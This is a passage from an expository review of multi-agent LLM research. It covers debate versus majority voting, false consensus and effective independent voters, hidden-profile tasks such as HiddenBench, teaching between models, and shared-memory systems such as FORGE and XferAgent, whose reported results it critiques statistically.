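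The model also gives every peer's answer equal weight. Real agents don't do this, since a stated track record changes how far a message moves them. Unequal weights can make the expected belief rise. Take the agent with weights 3 and 2 again, and let it read one answer from a similar peer. If right answers count double, perhaps because the peer is more confident when it is right, the expected belief becomes

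$$0.6 \times \tfrac{5}{7} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{3}{6} \approx 0.63.$$

If wrong answers count double instead, it falls to 0.57. So unequal weights help only when they follow accuracy.

In the model, all agents have the same information. Of the model's premises, this one fails most completely in practice, because developers often split a job among agents so that each reads different material. An agent that has seen an error log can overturn the group's conclusion with one sentence, but a vote over the initial answers can't use that sentence.

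Finally, answers in the model come without reasons. In many fields it is easier to check a solution than to find one, so a single agent with a sound proof should be able to persuade a wrong majority. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, tested whether reasons matter apart from the answers attached to them. They took debates between two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B, that began with both right and wrong answers. They paired correct and incorrect reasoning of equal length from the agents' messages, and removed all stated answers and references to options. Models that read the correct reasoning favoured the right answer more than those that read the incorrect reasoning, by 4.6 to 5.5 logits for Qwen and about 2 for OLMo.

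This gap shows that agents do more than count answers, but it doesn't show that they check the reasoning. An agent that accepted every argument it read would produce the same gap. Debate improves beliefs on average only if sound arguments are more persuasive than unsound ones.

Accuracy is a more direct test. Zhao and colleagues used a final step that takes a vote and then asks a model to judge the candidates. This step scored 76.5% on the agents' initial answers and 78.5% on their answers after three rounds of debate, so it does not explain the gain by itself. Agents that reconsidered their answers without seeing the others' might have made some of the same gain. Ordinary debate also beat a vote over 20 samples, by 74.8% to 71.6% on Qwen and 60.1% to 58.2% on OLMo. But without one set of 60 questions about morality, debate's lead on Qwen falls from 3.2 points to 0.8.

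Zhao and colleagues also give a useful way to account for such gains:

$$\text{gain over the vote} = H R + U I - V L.$$

Here $H$ is the share of questions on which at least one agent starts out right but is outvoted, and $R$ is the fraction of these that debate rescues. $U$ is the share on which nobody starts out right, and $I$ is the fraction of these that debate solves anyway. $V$ is the share that the vote gets right, and $L$ is the fraction of these that debate spoils. Suppose $V$ is 80%, $H$ is 10%, and debate never solves a question that nobody had right. If debate spoils 2% of the vote's right answers, it loses 1.6 percentage points of accuracy and must rescue 16% of the outvoted answers to break even. So debate can correct many individual mistakes and still gain very little over the vote.

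Agents also tend to abandon outvoted right answers within a few rounds. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues used four variants of Qwen, made by adding a little random noise to its weights. At the start, at least one agent was right on 84.0% of questions, and the vote was right on 72.3%. After five rounds of debate, both figures were 76.3%. Some of the outvoted right answers had won the vote, and no agent still held the rest.

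Other theorists have proved that debate can help. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues, who treat debate as inference about a hidden concept and give conditions under which it beats a vote. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each agent's private critique of the discussion to the model of Choi and colleagues, and shows that expected belief in the correct answer rises if the critique tends to favour that answer. These theorems don't contradict one another because they start from different assumptions, and which assumptions fit a given team has to be tested.

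### Diverse starting answers and stated confidence

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (January 2026) proposed two changes to debate in response to the martingale argument. One is to start from more varied answers, by sampling ten and picking five that include as many different ones as possible. This raised the share of questions for which at least one starting answer was right from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

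Starting with diverse answers doesn't break the martingale, because the agents still update in the same way. It only makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer. Zhu and colleagues prove that this improves debate, but their proof assumes that groups with more distinct answers succeed at least as often as groups with fewer. That assumption could fail when the right answer is also the most common one, because selecting for variety then removes copies of it.

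Their other change does break the martingale. Each agent reports its confidence from 0 to 10, and the others rely more on confident answers. If confident answers are right more often, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round. Without further training, models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach the agents to report their confidence accurately and to use other agents' reports. This training changed the agents' weights before the debates began, so the gains don't come from messages alone.

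The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Diverse start | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Diverse start and confidence | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Diverse start, trained without confidence | 74.0 | 70.0 |

The combination beat the vote on all six benchmarks with both models, and on two subject tests that Zhu and colleagues report separately. The margins ranged from 0.2 to 7.1 points. On the full MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, the margins were only 0.5 and 0.2 points for the two models, and a diverse start alone did worse than the vote.

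The last row of the table suggests that confidence helps beyond the effect of training agents to combine answers. Whether discussion is needed is less clear, because the vote in this comparison counts all answers equally. If weighting each trained agent's vote by its stated confidence worked as well without debate, the gain would be due to calibration.

### Agreement without independence

Batra and colleagues measured how debate affects both agreement and accuracy. They compared three group decisions on questions with a known answer: the majority of the three initial answers, the majority after three rounds of debate, and the majority after three rounds of independent reflection. Debate improved accuracy over the initial vote by 1.2 percentage points on Qwen (from 88.0% to 89.2%), 1.2 on Gemma, and 0.5 on Llama, where the confidence interval includes zero. These figures include only questions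 for which every agent gave a readable answer at the start and at the end. If all questions are included, the gain appears to be about three points, because unreadable answers were most common in the initial round and counted against the initial vote.

Batra and colleagues describe the vote and the debate as matched in computation, but the vote uses 3 responses and the debate uses 12. A larger vote might achieve some of the same one-point gain. The average also hides differences between subjects. On Llama, debate raised accuracy by 4.2 points on safety questions and lowered it by 4.1 points on knowledge questions.

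Debate had a clearer effect on false consensus, where all three agents agree on a wrong answer. Compared with reflection, it raised the rate of false consensus by 3.1 points on Qwen (from 6.6% to 9.8%, with the difference calculated before rounding), 3.6 on Gemma and 7.4 on Llama (from 11.8% to 19.2%). When the initial majority was wrong, debating agents ended up unanimous on that answer 76% of the time on both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% on Qwen and 43% on Llama for agents that only reflected.

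Agreement among several agents is stronger evidence than one agent's answer only if they did not get the answer from one another. This matters because people and programs often treat agreement as a sign that an answer is right. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) points out that the mathematical guarantee behind voting also fails when voters make the same mistakes. Copies of one model share many mistakes even before they exchange messages.

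To measure the loss, Batra and colleagues calculate the number of effective independent voters. Score each agent 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let $r$ be the correlation between the scores of two agents. If one agent's score has variance $\sigma^2$, the average score of three agents has variance $\sigma^2(1 + 2r)/3$. The average of $n$ independent agents has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives

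$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2r}.$$

With $r = 0$ the three agents count as three voters, and with $r = 1$ they count as one.

On questions where the agents had disagreed at the start, three agents that debated for twelve rounds counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters, depending on the model, while three that reflected for twelve rounds counted as 1.70 to 2.10. A typical value of 1.05 for debate gives $1 + 2r = 3/1.05 \approx 2.86$, so $r \approx 0.93$, which means the agents were nearly always right together or wrong together. A typical value of 1.9 for reflection gives $1 + 2r = 3/1.9 \approx 1.58$, so $r \approx 0.29$.

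A group with few effective voters can still be right. If one agent finds a proof and the other two check and accept it, the discussion has succeeded, even though $n_{\text{eff}}$ will be close to 1. $n_{\text{eff}}$ measures how much extra evidence the agreement provides, which is almost none after a long debate. In these debates the agents seldom adopted a minority view. When a group started with a two-to-one split and became unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer in 73 to 83% of cases.

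A developer who wants to use agreement as a measure of confidence should save the answers that agents give before they exchange messages. Three matching initial answers are better evidence than three matching final ones, though weaker than three matching answers from unrelated models.

### When each agent holds a different part of the evidence

In all of these experiments, every agent could read the whole question. The case for discussion is stronger when the evidence is divided among the agents. Social psychologists have studied such problems, which they call "hidden profiles", since the 1980s. In a hidden profile, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the right one becomes clear only when people combine the facts that each of them holds alone.

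*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one of them, four agents must choose where to evacuate a town. All four know that one destination lies across a bridge and has hotels ready with supplies. One agent also knows that the river's surface is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out this destination, but together they do. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

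Li and colleagues kept a generated task only if agents with partial information chose correctly at most 20% of the time, so a vote among those agents would usually fail. On three tasks, discussion raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 agents from 0.8% to 23.3%, but a single GPT-4.1 agent with all the facts was right 73.3% of the time. Human groups improved from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

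Across 15 models and the whole benchmark, groups with divided information scored 30.1% after discussion, and single agents with complete information scored 80.7%. Gemini-2.5-Pro groups did best, with 67.1%, still 31 points below the model's score with complete information. Discussion did not improve GPT-5-Nano's score.

The agents mostly failed to share what they knew. When Li and colleagues made every agent state all its facts in the opening round, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. So the agents could combine the facts once they had them. Without this rule, they tended to discuss what everyone already knew and agree too early. Longer discussions didn't fix this, and GPT-4.1 did best with 15 rounds and worse with 20. Instructing the agents to share everything raised GPT-4.1's accuracy only to 46.7% on the three tasks. Telling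 one agent to dissent roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

A modest change in procedure worked much better. For two rounds, each agent had to share one or two facts relevant to the decision and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the best evidence and voted. On the 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score to 80.0% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's to 72.7%. Gemini's improvement may be overstated, because it started at 17.3% on these tasks but scored 55.0% on the full benchmark. Still, the result fits the diagnosis that the agents needed a reason to mention what only they knew. *Consilience* (2026), which proposes another way of controlling communication in such tasks, also concludes that adding agents or rounds does not guarantee better reasoning.

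In *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), each agent in a network can exchange messages only with its neighbours, and the whole network has to solve a problem such as electing a single leader or pairing agents off without conflicts. A run counts as solved only if all the agents' final answers together form a valid solution. In networks of 4 to 16 agents, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 80% of the problems, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 70%. Several models almost always succeeded when the agents only had to agree on the same number, 0 or 1. They did much worse when the agents had to choose a minimal set of coordinators, where the best model succeeded 73% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate on every problem fell to nearly zero in networks of 100 agents.

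These problems test how well agents coordinate more than how well they pool evidence, but the transcripts show some of the same weaknesses. Agents generally accepted what their neighbours told them, including false claims about the network, and some groups agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out.

The models in both benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable. They may also be better at pooling what they know, but general ability does not guarantee this. In HiddenBench, versions of GPT-5 did little better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, even though they reasoned well when they had all the facts. For now, a developer who divides information among agents would do better to have them report their facts before giving opinions than to rely on a stronger model to ask the right questions.

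## How lessons pass between agents and last beyond a conversation

In most of the debate experiments, agents discuss one question and then stop. A lesson is more useful if it also helps with later questions, and more useful still if it helps agents outside the conversation. Researchers first studied this by having one model teach another inside a single prompt. More recent systems save lessons in a shared memory, so they remain available after the conversation ends, including to agents that never exchanged a message with the agent that wrote them.

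### One model teaching another

In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) had a larger language model explain questions to a smaller one. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each depend on several facts. The student, Flan-T5-Large, got 58% right when it used its own explanations and 63% when it used explanations from the larger Flan-T5-XL. The explanations supplied background facts without stating the answer. When the roles were reversed, the weaker model's explanations lowered the stronger model's accuracy.

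The student did better when the teacher explained only some of the questions. The teacher used a few examples of the student's behaviour to predict which questions an explanation would help with. The student reached 71% when the teacher explained the most promising 40% of questions, but fell back to 63% when it explained the rest as well. The teacher had the right answers when it made these predictions, and choosing questions this way helped much less when it didn't.

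Saha and colleagues also tested whether teaching helps the student with new questions. The earlier results don't show adaptation, because the student had read an explanation of each question it answered. In this test, LLaMA-65B explained ten questions to LLaMA-7B, two at a time, and the student then answered new questions without help. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 61.6%. Examples with answers but no explanations raised it to 59%, so more than half of the gain came from seeing solved examples. When the examples came with the student's own explanations instead, its accuracy fell as the number of examples grew.

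In *Social Learning*, Mohtashami, Hartmann and colleagues (2023) considered teachers that hold private data, such as text messages that users have marked as spam. A teacher can't share this data, so it sends the student either a written instruction or invented examples. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a student running PaLM 2-S scored 63.4% with eight invented examples and 64.1% with eight real ones.

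Some of the invented solutions were wrong, but they did no measurable harm. Mohtashami and colleagues suspect that the student solved the problems with abilities it already had, and that the examples only taught it the answer format and to work step by step. Without examples, the student scored 0% because the test requires a special marker before the final answer. Telling it about the marker raised the score only to 16.4%. Instructions from a teacher running the same model left the score at 0% because the teacher often left out the marker. Teaching can therefore raise a student's score a lot even if the teacher has no more knowledge of the subject than the student.

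Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, studied how well models learn from correction. They paired a student, Gemma-3-12B, with a teacher that could see the answer to a hard mathematics problem, and measured the probability the student assigned to the right answer after each of the teacher's turns. This probability showed no clear trend in the unmodified student, but it rose over the conversation in a version trained on successful dialogues.

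Cook and colleagues got larger gains from reinforcement learning. Training on mathematics dialogues also made the student better at using feedback on coding problems, and training on code helped with mathematics. Although this training changes the weights, it improves the model's ability to adapt through messages afterward. A stronger teacher gave more useful feedback at test time but made little difference during training.

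### The shared-memory cycle

Most systems with a shared memory run some version of this cycle:

1. The program logs an agent's attempt at a task.
2. A grader, a reward signal or the agent itself judges how the attempt went.
3. A language model writes a lesson from the log.
4. The program merges the lesson with similar ones in the store, or adds it as a new entry.
5. When an agent starts a new task, the program searches the store for related lessons.
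6. It copies the best matches into the agent's context.
7. After the task, it updates the scores of the lessons it used.

*Agent KB* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) presents a store of lessons for agents that run on different frameworks, the programs that connect a model to its tools. In one example, an agent was asked for the distance between the first two atoms in a protein file. Without the store, it used the first two lines that looked like atoms, including lines that described solvent, and reported 0.961 ångströms. With the store, it had instructions to skip such lines and compare the result with known bond lengths, and it gave the correct distance of 1.456 ångströms.

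Agent KB uses two helper agents to search its store. One looks up general plans for the kind of problem at hand. The other reads the log of the main agent's attempt, looks for errors, and retrieves lessons about the steps where they occurred. The main test used GAIA, a set of questions that test general assistants and require web searches, tools and several steps of reasoning. The agent attempted each question, received advice from both helpers, and tried again. GPT-4.1's score on 165 questions rose from 55.15% to 61.21%.

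In that comparison, the agent with memory gets two attempts and the agent without memory gets only one. Agents often change their answers when asked to reconsider, even with no new information, so memory may account for only part of the improvement.

### Copying the best performer's memory

The simplest way to share a memory is to copy all of it, as in *FORGE* (Bogdanov, Lung and colleagues, 2026). Several instances of an agent practise the same task separately. When an instance fails, a reflection agent running on the same model turns the log into rules, worked examples or both, and adds them to that instance's memory. This step resembles *Reflexion*, but at the end of each stage the program also copies the best-performing instance's memory to the other instances. The program freezes an instance once its performance has converged.

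Bogdanov and colleagues tested FORGE in CAGE-2, a simulation in which an agent defends a computer network against a scripted attacker for 30 steps. Rewards in CAGE-2 are penalties, so a better return means a smaller loss. They tried four models with three kinds of memory each, and in all 12 combinations FORGE improved the average return by 29 to 72% over isolated learning in the style of *Reflexion*. The share of runs with very large losses fell to about 1% in the best case. Models that started out weaker gained the most.

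To find out which part of the method mattered, Bogdanov and colleagues removed graduation. The gains remained, and the main drawback was extra computation, so they attribute the gains to the copying. But this leaves two possible explanations. The agents may have benefited from lessons they hadn't learned themselves, or the program may have benefited from having several learners to choose from. A fair test of the second explanation would let the same number of agents learn alone and then use only the best one's memory.

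The instance with the best score in a stage may also have just been lucky, because returns in CAGE-2 vary widely and include occasional disasters. If the program copies a lucky instance's memory to the other agents, it replaces their own lessons with mediocre ones. The results suggest that this didn't happen often enough to cancel the benefit of copying, but all of the evidence comes from one simulated environment and one type of attacker. Rules that work against an attacker with predictable habits could fail against a different one.

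### Pooling insights in a central library

FORGE suits agents that all practise the same task. If one agent writes code and another analyses company accounts, copying either agent's memory to both would discard what the other had learned. *Federation over Text* (Yao, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) instead merges lessons from agents with different tasks. The name refers to federated learning, in which many devices train a common model on private data and send a server only their changes to the weights, whereas these agents send text.

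In each round, an agent solves its own task using the current library of insights. It then reflects on what it did and writes a short trace explaining when and how to apply the skills it used, leaving out the original problem. A model on the server groups traces and older insights that involve similar skills, looks for connections between them, and writes new insights. One trace can contribute to several insights, so experience from mathematics and programming can contribute to a rule that helps with chemistry. The server then sends the whole library to every agent.

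The method skips part of the cycle. Nobody tells the agents whether their answers were right, and the server doesn't record how well each insight performs.

Yao and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents to build a library from 23 everyday office and programming tasks in the PinchBench benchmark. They tested the library on those tasks, on other PinchBench tasks, and on a second benchmark, ClawEval. The table gives scores in percent.

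| Shared memory | Original tasks | New PinchBench tasks | ClawEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 84.7 | 56.5 |
| All traces, unmerged | 87.0 | 76.9 | 69.6 |
| Insights merged within each agent | 89.9 | 77.4 | 73.7 |
| Insights merged across agents | 94.2 | 92.2 | 74.7 |

Comparing the last two rows is the best test of whether sharing between agents matters, because both use experience from the same tasks. Merging across agents gained almost 15 points on the new PinchBench tasks but only 1 point on ClawEval. Some of the 15 points may come from a shorter context, because the library merged across agents is about 2,000 tokens long and the other is about 40,000.

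A harder test used 2,500 agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. The model answered only 2.5% of them correctly by itself, so nearly all the traces came from failed attempts. The library still raised the same model's score from 53.5% to 69.0% on GPQA Diamond, a different set of science questions, and from 43.3% to 56.7% on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition.

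Yao and colleagues think the server can extract sound lessons from many flawed traces by comparing them. They may be right, since a failed attempt can still include a good method. But the library might also help just because it contains sensible advice about careful reasoning, which a model could write without reading any traces. The main comparisons on these benchmarks don't include a library written that way. Yao and colleagues did run this kind of control in another experiment, where agents read machine-learning papers and proposed ideas that might guide later research. A human judge found that the library could have guided 28 of 50 later papers, compared with 20 for ideas the model produced from keywords alone.

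Performance rose as more agents contributed to the library, but fell slightly when agents reflected alone for three or five rounds between merges. The libraries for everyday tasks settled at about 25 insights, and most agents used about two of them.

### Local and shared graphs

*XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) gives each agent its own memory in addition to a shared one, whereas a central library gives every agent the same text, whatever that agent has already learned. Each memory is a graph in which nodes are lessons and links connect related lessons. A node records whether the lesson came from a success or a failure, which agents contributed it, and how agents performed when they had it in their prompts. An agent's own graph can keep details such as tool results. The program removes the original task, the final answer and the full log before a lesson enters the shared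 graph.

XferAgent limits merging because two lessons can sound alike and still give different advice. It converts each new lesson into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for sufficiently similar existing lessons of the same type (success or failure). If it finds none, it creates a new node. If it finds one, it merges the two. If it finds several, it merges the new lesson with the closest only when that one is clearly closer than the next closest, and otherwise keeps the new lesson separate. A merged node keeps the names of all its contributors and a separate record for each agent that has used it.

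When an agent receives a task, it finds the shared lessons most similar to the task description. The program then follows links from these to related lessons, because a useful lesson may share few words with the task. For instance, a task about a spreadsheet might match a lesson on reading files, which links to one on checking units. The program ranks the lessons by relevance, past outcomes and the number of agents that contributed them, then sends the agent a connected part of the graph. The agent combines this with its own lessons and puts the best few in its prompt, up to three in the default settings for GAIA.

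### Scoring a lesson by its results

Suppose other agents have had a lesson in their prompts for $n$ tasks, and $z$ of those tasks succeeded. XferAgent gives the lesson the score

$$s = \frac{z + \kappa u_0}{n + \kappa},$$

where $u_0$ is the score of an untested lesson and $\kappa$ sets how strongly the score stays near that value. With 6 successes in 8 uses, $u_0 = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 4$,

$$s = \frac{6 + 4 \times 0.5}{8 + 4} = \frac{8}{12} \approx 0.67.$$

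The result is lower than the raw success rate of 0.75 because the formula in effect adds four imaginary uses, two of them successful. This keeps a lesson with one lucky success from scoring 1.

The receiving agent then treats 0.67 as its own starting value. If it uses the lesson twice and fails both times, the score becomes

$$\frac{0 + 4 \times 0.67}{2 + 4} \approx 0.44.$$

Pooling all ten uses would have given a score of 8/14, or 0.57. The actual score is lower because the other agents' record counts as only four uses, however long it is. Even if they had succeeded in 600 of 800 uses, two failures by the receiving agent would reduce the score to 0.50. This limit makes sense when agents differ a lot, since a lesson that works for one may not work for another, but it wastes evidence when agents are nearly identical.

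XferAgent also adds a bonus for lessons that agents have rarely used,

$$c\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+T)}{\max(1,n)}},$$

where $T$ is the total number of uses of all the lessons under comparison, and caps the sum at 1. Take $T = 100$ and $c = 0.25$, the value Li and colleagues used for one benchmark. The lesson in the example, with its ten uses, rises from 0.44 to about 0.61. A lesson nobody has tried goes from 0.5 to the cap of 1, so it outranks the tested one on this measure. Trying out new lessons is worthwhile when the results feed back into the scores. But in their main tests, Li and colleagues froze all the scores, so agents could try unproven lessons without the system learning anything from the results.

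### Which lesson deserves the credit

After each task, XferAgent records the result for every lesson in the prompt. If a prompt contains three lessons and the agent succeeds, XferAgent credits all three with a success, even if the agent ignored two of them and would have succeeded without any of them. This is an example of the credit-assignment problem, the problem of working out what contributed to a result.

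This can reverse the ranking of lessons. Suppose lesson A tends to come up on easy tasks, which the agent solves 90% of the time with or without it. Lesson B comes up on hard tasks and raises the success rate from 10% to 40%. After many uses, A's score approaches 0.9 and B's approaches 0.4, so the memory would rank A above B even though only B helps.

A better measure compares what happens with and without the lesson, as in the counterfactual definition of adaptation. *MemCredit* (2026) defines a memory's credit along these lines. If $S$ is the set of other memories in the context and $Y$ is the result, the credit of memory $m$ is

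$$E[Y \mid S \text{ and } m] - E[Y \mid S].$$

In the example, A would get 0 and B would get 0.3. The credit depends on $S$. If two lessons both tell the agent to check its units, removing either one changes nothing, so both seem worthless, but deleting both would lose the advice. *MemCredit* handles this by measuring each memory alongside many sets of others, including some that don't contain its duplicate.

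Comparisons of this kind can clearly identify useful memories, but may not clearly distinguish harmful ones from irrelevant ones. In *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), adding a useful memory raised the task score by 0.307 on average, while irrelevant memories changed it by −0.009 and harmful ones by −0.033. The method also requires extra runs, which is a problem if a task is expensive or involves an action the agent can't undo, such as sending an email.

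A memory also can't earn a score if the program never retrieves it. In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) studied memories of long conversations and found that the program never retrieved 54% of the memories needed to answer questions on one benchmark and 67% on another. Such a memory gets an estimate of zero, the same as one that agents have tried and found useless. They therefore reserve a few places in the context for memories chosen at random, with known probabilities. XferAgent's bonus has a similar purpose, but it doesn't choose lessons at random, so it can't separate a lesson's effect from the effect of the tasks it is retrieved for.

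With random selection, a needed memory had a higher estimated value than an unneeded one 66% of the time, up from 54% before; chance would be 50%. Behnam and Wang also found that a memory's measured value on past questions did not predict its value on new ones. They studied facts from conversations, and general lessons may carry over better. But if the same holds for lessons, a program could not determine which lesson to retrieve next even with an exact measure of how much each had contributed to past results.

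Poor selection of lessons probably matters more as a memory grows. In *COUNTERMEM* (2026), agents attempted new tasks after collecting experience from increasing numbers of earlier ones. Their scores rose and then fell with ReasoningBank, a memory that stores strategies drawn from successes and failures. Scores kept rising with COUNTERMEM's own method, which favours corrections that produced larger improvements when checked and that later helped when agents reused them.

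### How much the lessons help

Li and colleagues compared XferAgent with an agent without memory and with five other memory systems: Agent KB, ReasoningBank, ExpGraph (which also links lessons in a graph), and two general-purpose memory stores, Mem0 and LightMem. They used the 301 GAIA test questions with two models, 274 household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, and 60 short programming tasks from MBPP. The table gives success rates in percent.

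| Memory | GAIA (GPT-5.6 Luna) | GAIA (Qwen3-Next-80B) | ALFWorld (Qwen3.8-27B) | MBPP (Llama-3.1-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XferAgent | 52.16 | 29.57 | 88.7 | 53.3 |
| None | 48.17 | 27.57 | 84.7 | 50.0 |
| ExpGraph | 47.51 | 27.24 | 88.3 | 48.3 |
| Agent KB | 46.51 | 28.90 | 88.3 | 50.0 |
| ReasoningBank | 46.18 | 26.91 | 85.0 | 46.7 |
| Mem0 | 44.85 | 25.91 | 84.7 | 45.0 |
| LightMem | 41.86 | 21.59 | 81.8 | 40.0 |

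With GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest model in the comparison, XferAgent scored 4 points higher than the agent without memory, while all five rival systems scored lower than that agent. So shared experience doesn't always help, and it may distract a model that is already capable. However, Li and colleagues had to adapt the rival systems to their own tests, and the original developers might have got better results.

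Most of these margins are small in numbers of tasks. XferAgent beat Agent KB by two questions on GAIA with the Qwen model, by one task on ALFWorld and by two on MBPP. On GAIA with Luna, it answered 157 questions correctly, compared with 145 for the agent without memory. The likelihood of a 12-question difference arising by chance depends on how many questions only one of the two agents got right. If XferAgent alone was right on 36 questions and the other agent alone on 24, a difference of at least 12 in either direction would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The result would be significant at the usual 5% level only if there were about 30 such questions or fewer.

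Another experiment suggests that accuracy varies a lot between repeated runs. Li and colleagues varied XferAgent's settings on 45 GAIA questions. Two of the settings, the size of the retrieved graph and the caution about merging, did not change which lessons reached the agent, so accuracy should have stayed the same apart from random variation. The four variants scored 51.1%, 46.7%, 51.1% and 48.9%, up to 11 points below the default's 57.8%, which was probably a lucky run.

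This random variation would be smaller on a larger test. If the spread across those five runs is typical, two runs of the same system on 301 questions would usually differ by about 2 points, so a gain of 4 points would be suggestive but not conclusive. XferAgent also beat the agent without memory in all four comparisons, by a total of 31 successes out of 936 attempts. This is decent evidence that its lessons help a little, but much weaker evidence that it beats the best rival.

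An ablation with Luna on the same 301 questions tested the agent's own lessons and shared lessons separately. The agent scored 50.83% with only shared lessons and 46.84% with only its own. Removing the shared lessons lowered the score by 5.3 points, while removing the agent's own lowered it by 1.3. Li and colleagues write that local experience contributed more, but their scores indicate the opposite. An agent with only its own lessons did slightly worse than one with no memory. If these differences are real, most of XferAgent's benefit came from other agents' experience. But the gap between the two versions is again 12 questions, so it could be partly chance.

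Ranking lessons by past results also seems to have helped. Without it, the agent's score fell to 48.17%, the same as the agent without memory. This suggests that even a crude rating, which credits every lesson in the prompt, is better than none, though this difference could also be due to chance.

Li and colleagues also ran XferAgent three times over 165 GAIA questions, updating its memory as it went. It had solved 56.4% of the questions at least once after the first pass, 67.9% after the second and 74.6% after the third. The agent without memory solved 52.1%, but it had only one attempt. Retrying alone can produce much of this gain. Tang and colleagues report that GPT-4.1's score, also on 165 GAIA questions, rose from 55.15% with one attempt to 68.48% when a correct answer on any of three attempts counted. Agent KB raised the three-attempt score to 73.94%, although that version also had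 other improvements, such as corrections to answer format.

### More agents or more experience

Li and colleagues tested whether shared lessons help more when more agents contribute them. They used groups of two, four and eight agents, with half of each group running on the SmolAgents framework and half on OWL. Each agent learned from 20 questions drawn from a pool of 105 and added its lessons to the shared graph. One SmolAgents agent, whose own memory was the same each time, then used the graph to answer 60 new questions. Its average accuracy rose from 40.4% with two contributors to 47.2% with four and 55.0% with eight.

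Larger groups also had more attempts to learn from, with 40 in total for two agents, 80 for four and 160 for eight. The improvement could therefore come from more contributors or just from more experience to choose from. Longer context is unlikely to explain it, because the receiving agent could put at most three lessons in its prompt in every condition.

The test also can't show whether lessons carry over from one framework to the other, because every group contained agents on both and none was compared with a group that used only SmolAgents. The average is sensitive to a few questions, because it gives equal weight to three levels of difficulty and the hardest level has only 13 questions. The agent solved two of these with two contributors and four with eight contributors, and the two extra questions account for about a third of the total gain.

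To separate these explanations, one could compare two agents that make 80 attempts each to eight agents that make 20 each on the same questions, so that both groups have a total experience of 160 attempts. If the larger group still helped more, the variety of its agents would be the likely reason. Running each group once with a single framework and once with both would show whether that variety needs to include different frameworks.

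## Which forms of experience help on new tasks

Some shared memories store whole logs, while others store only rules of a sentence or two. The next agent can see from a log exactly what worked before, but those details may be wrong for its own task. A rule applies to more tasks, but the agent has to work out the details itself. The more helpful form depends largely on how similar the new task is to the old one.

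### Four records of one attempt

*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines four forms of experience. Suppose an agent has to improve a program that predicts house prices. It reads the grading script and writes a new model, but the first run fails because the installed version of a library no longer accepts an option called `sparse`. The agent removes the option and finishes the job. The table gives a simplified version of what each form might preserve from this task.

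| Form | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | The task, then every command and its result, without the agent's reasoning | Read `evaluate.py`. Run the training script with `sparse=False`. Error: unexpected argument `sparse`. Run it without the option… |
| Workflow | A goal and the few commands that mattered | To train a model on a table of data: list the files, read the grading script, write the training script, run it |
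| Summary | A description of the task and a paragraph on what happened and why | The agent improved a house-price model. Its first run failed because the library had changed… |
| Insight | A title, a description and some advice, without file names or other details | Find out how the work will be graded before changing a model, and adapt to changes in libraries |

A language model writes the last three forms from the log. Kim and colleagues also had a model judge whether each attempt had succeeded, and gave it different instructions for failures. A workflow from a failed attempt lists commands to avoid, in the same layout as one that lists commands to copy. An agent that misreads the goal could easily follow the wrong workflow.

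### Positive and negative transfer

Transfer is the effect of experience from one task on performance in another. It is positive when a memory raises the agent's expected score on the new task, compared with having no memory, and negative when the memory lowers that score. An average over many tasks can hide both effects. If a memory lets the agent succeed on 20 tasks it would have failed but makes it fail 15 it would have passed, the average shows only a net gain of five.

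The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) separates three kinds of test: the same task again (or a near-duplicate), an unseen variant of a familiar kind of task, and a different task that shares some structure with the old one. An agent can pass the first and easiest kind by copying its old answer, so passing it doesn't show whether the agent can pass the other two.

### Memories from other benchmarks

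Kim and colleagues tested transfer between different kinds of programming task. They ran GPT-5-mini on six coding benchmarks and wrote memories from its attempts. The agent then tried each task again with three memories from the other benchmarks in its prompt. The table shows the percentage of tasks it solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Benchmark | None | Trajectory | Workflow | Summary | Insight |
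|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 91.0 | 94.0 | 92.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Aider Polyglot (exercises in several languages) | 47.0 | 49.0 | 47.0 | 46.0 | 47.0 |
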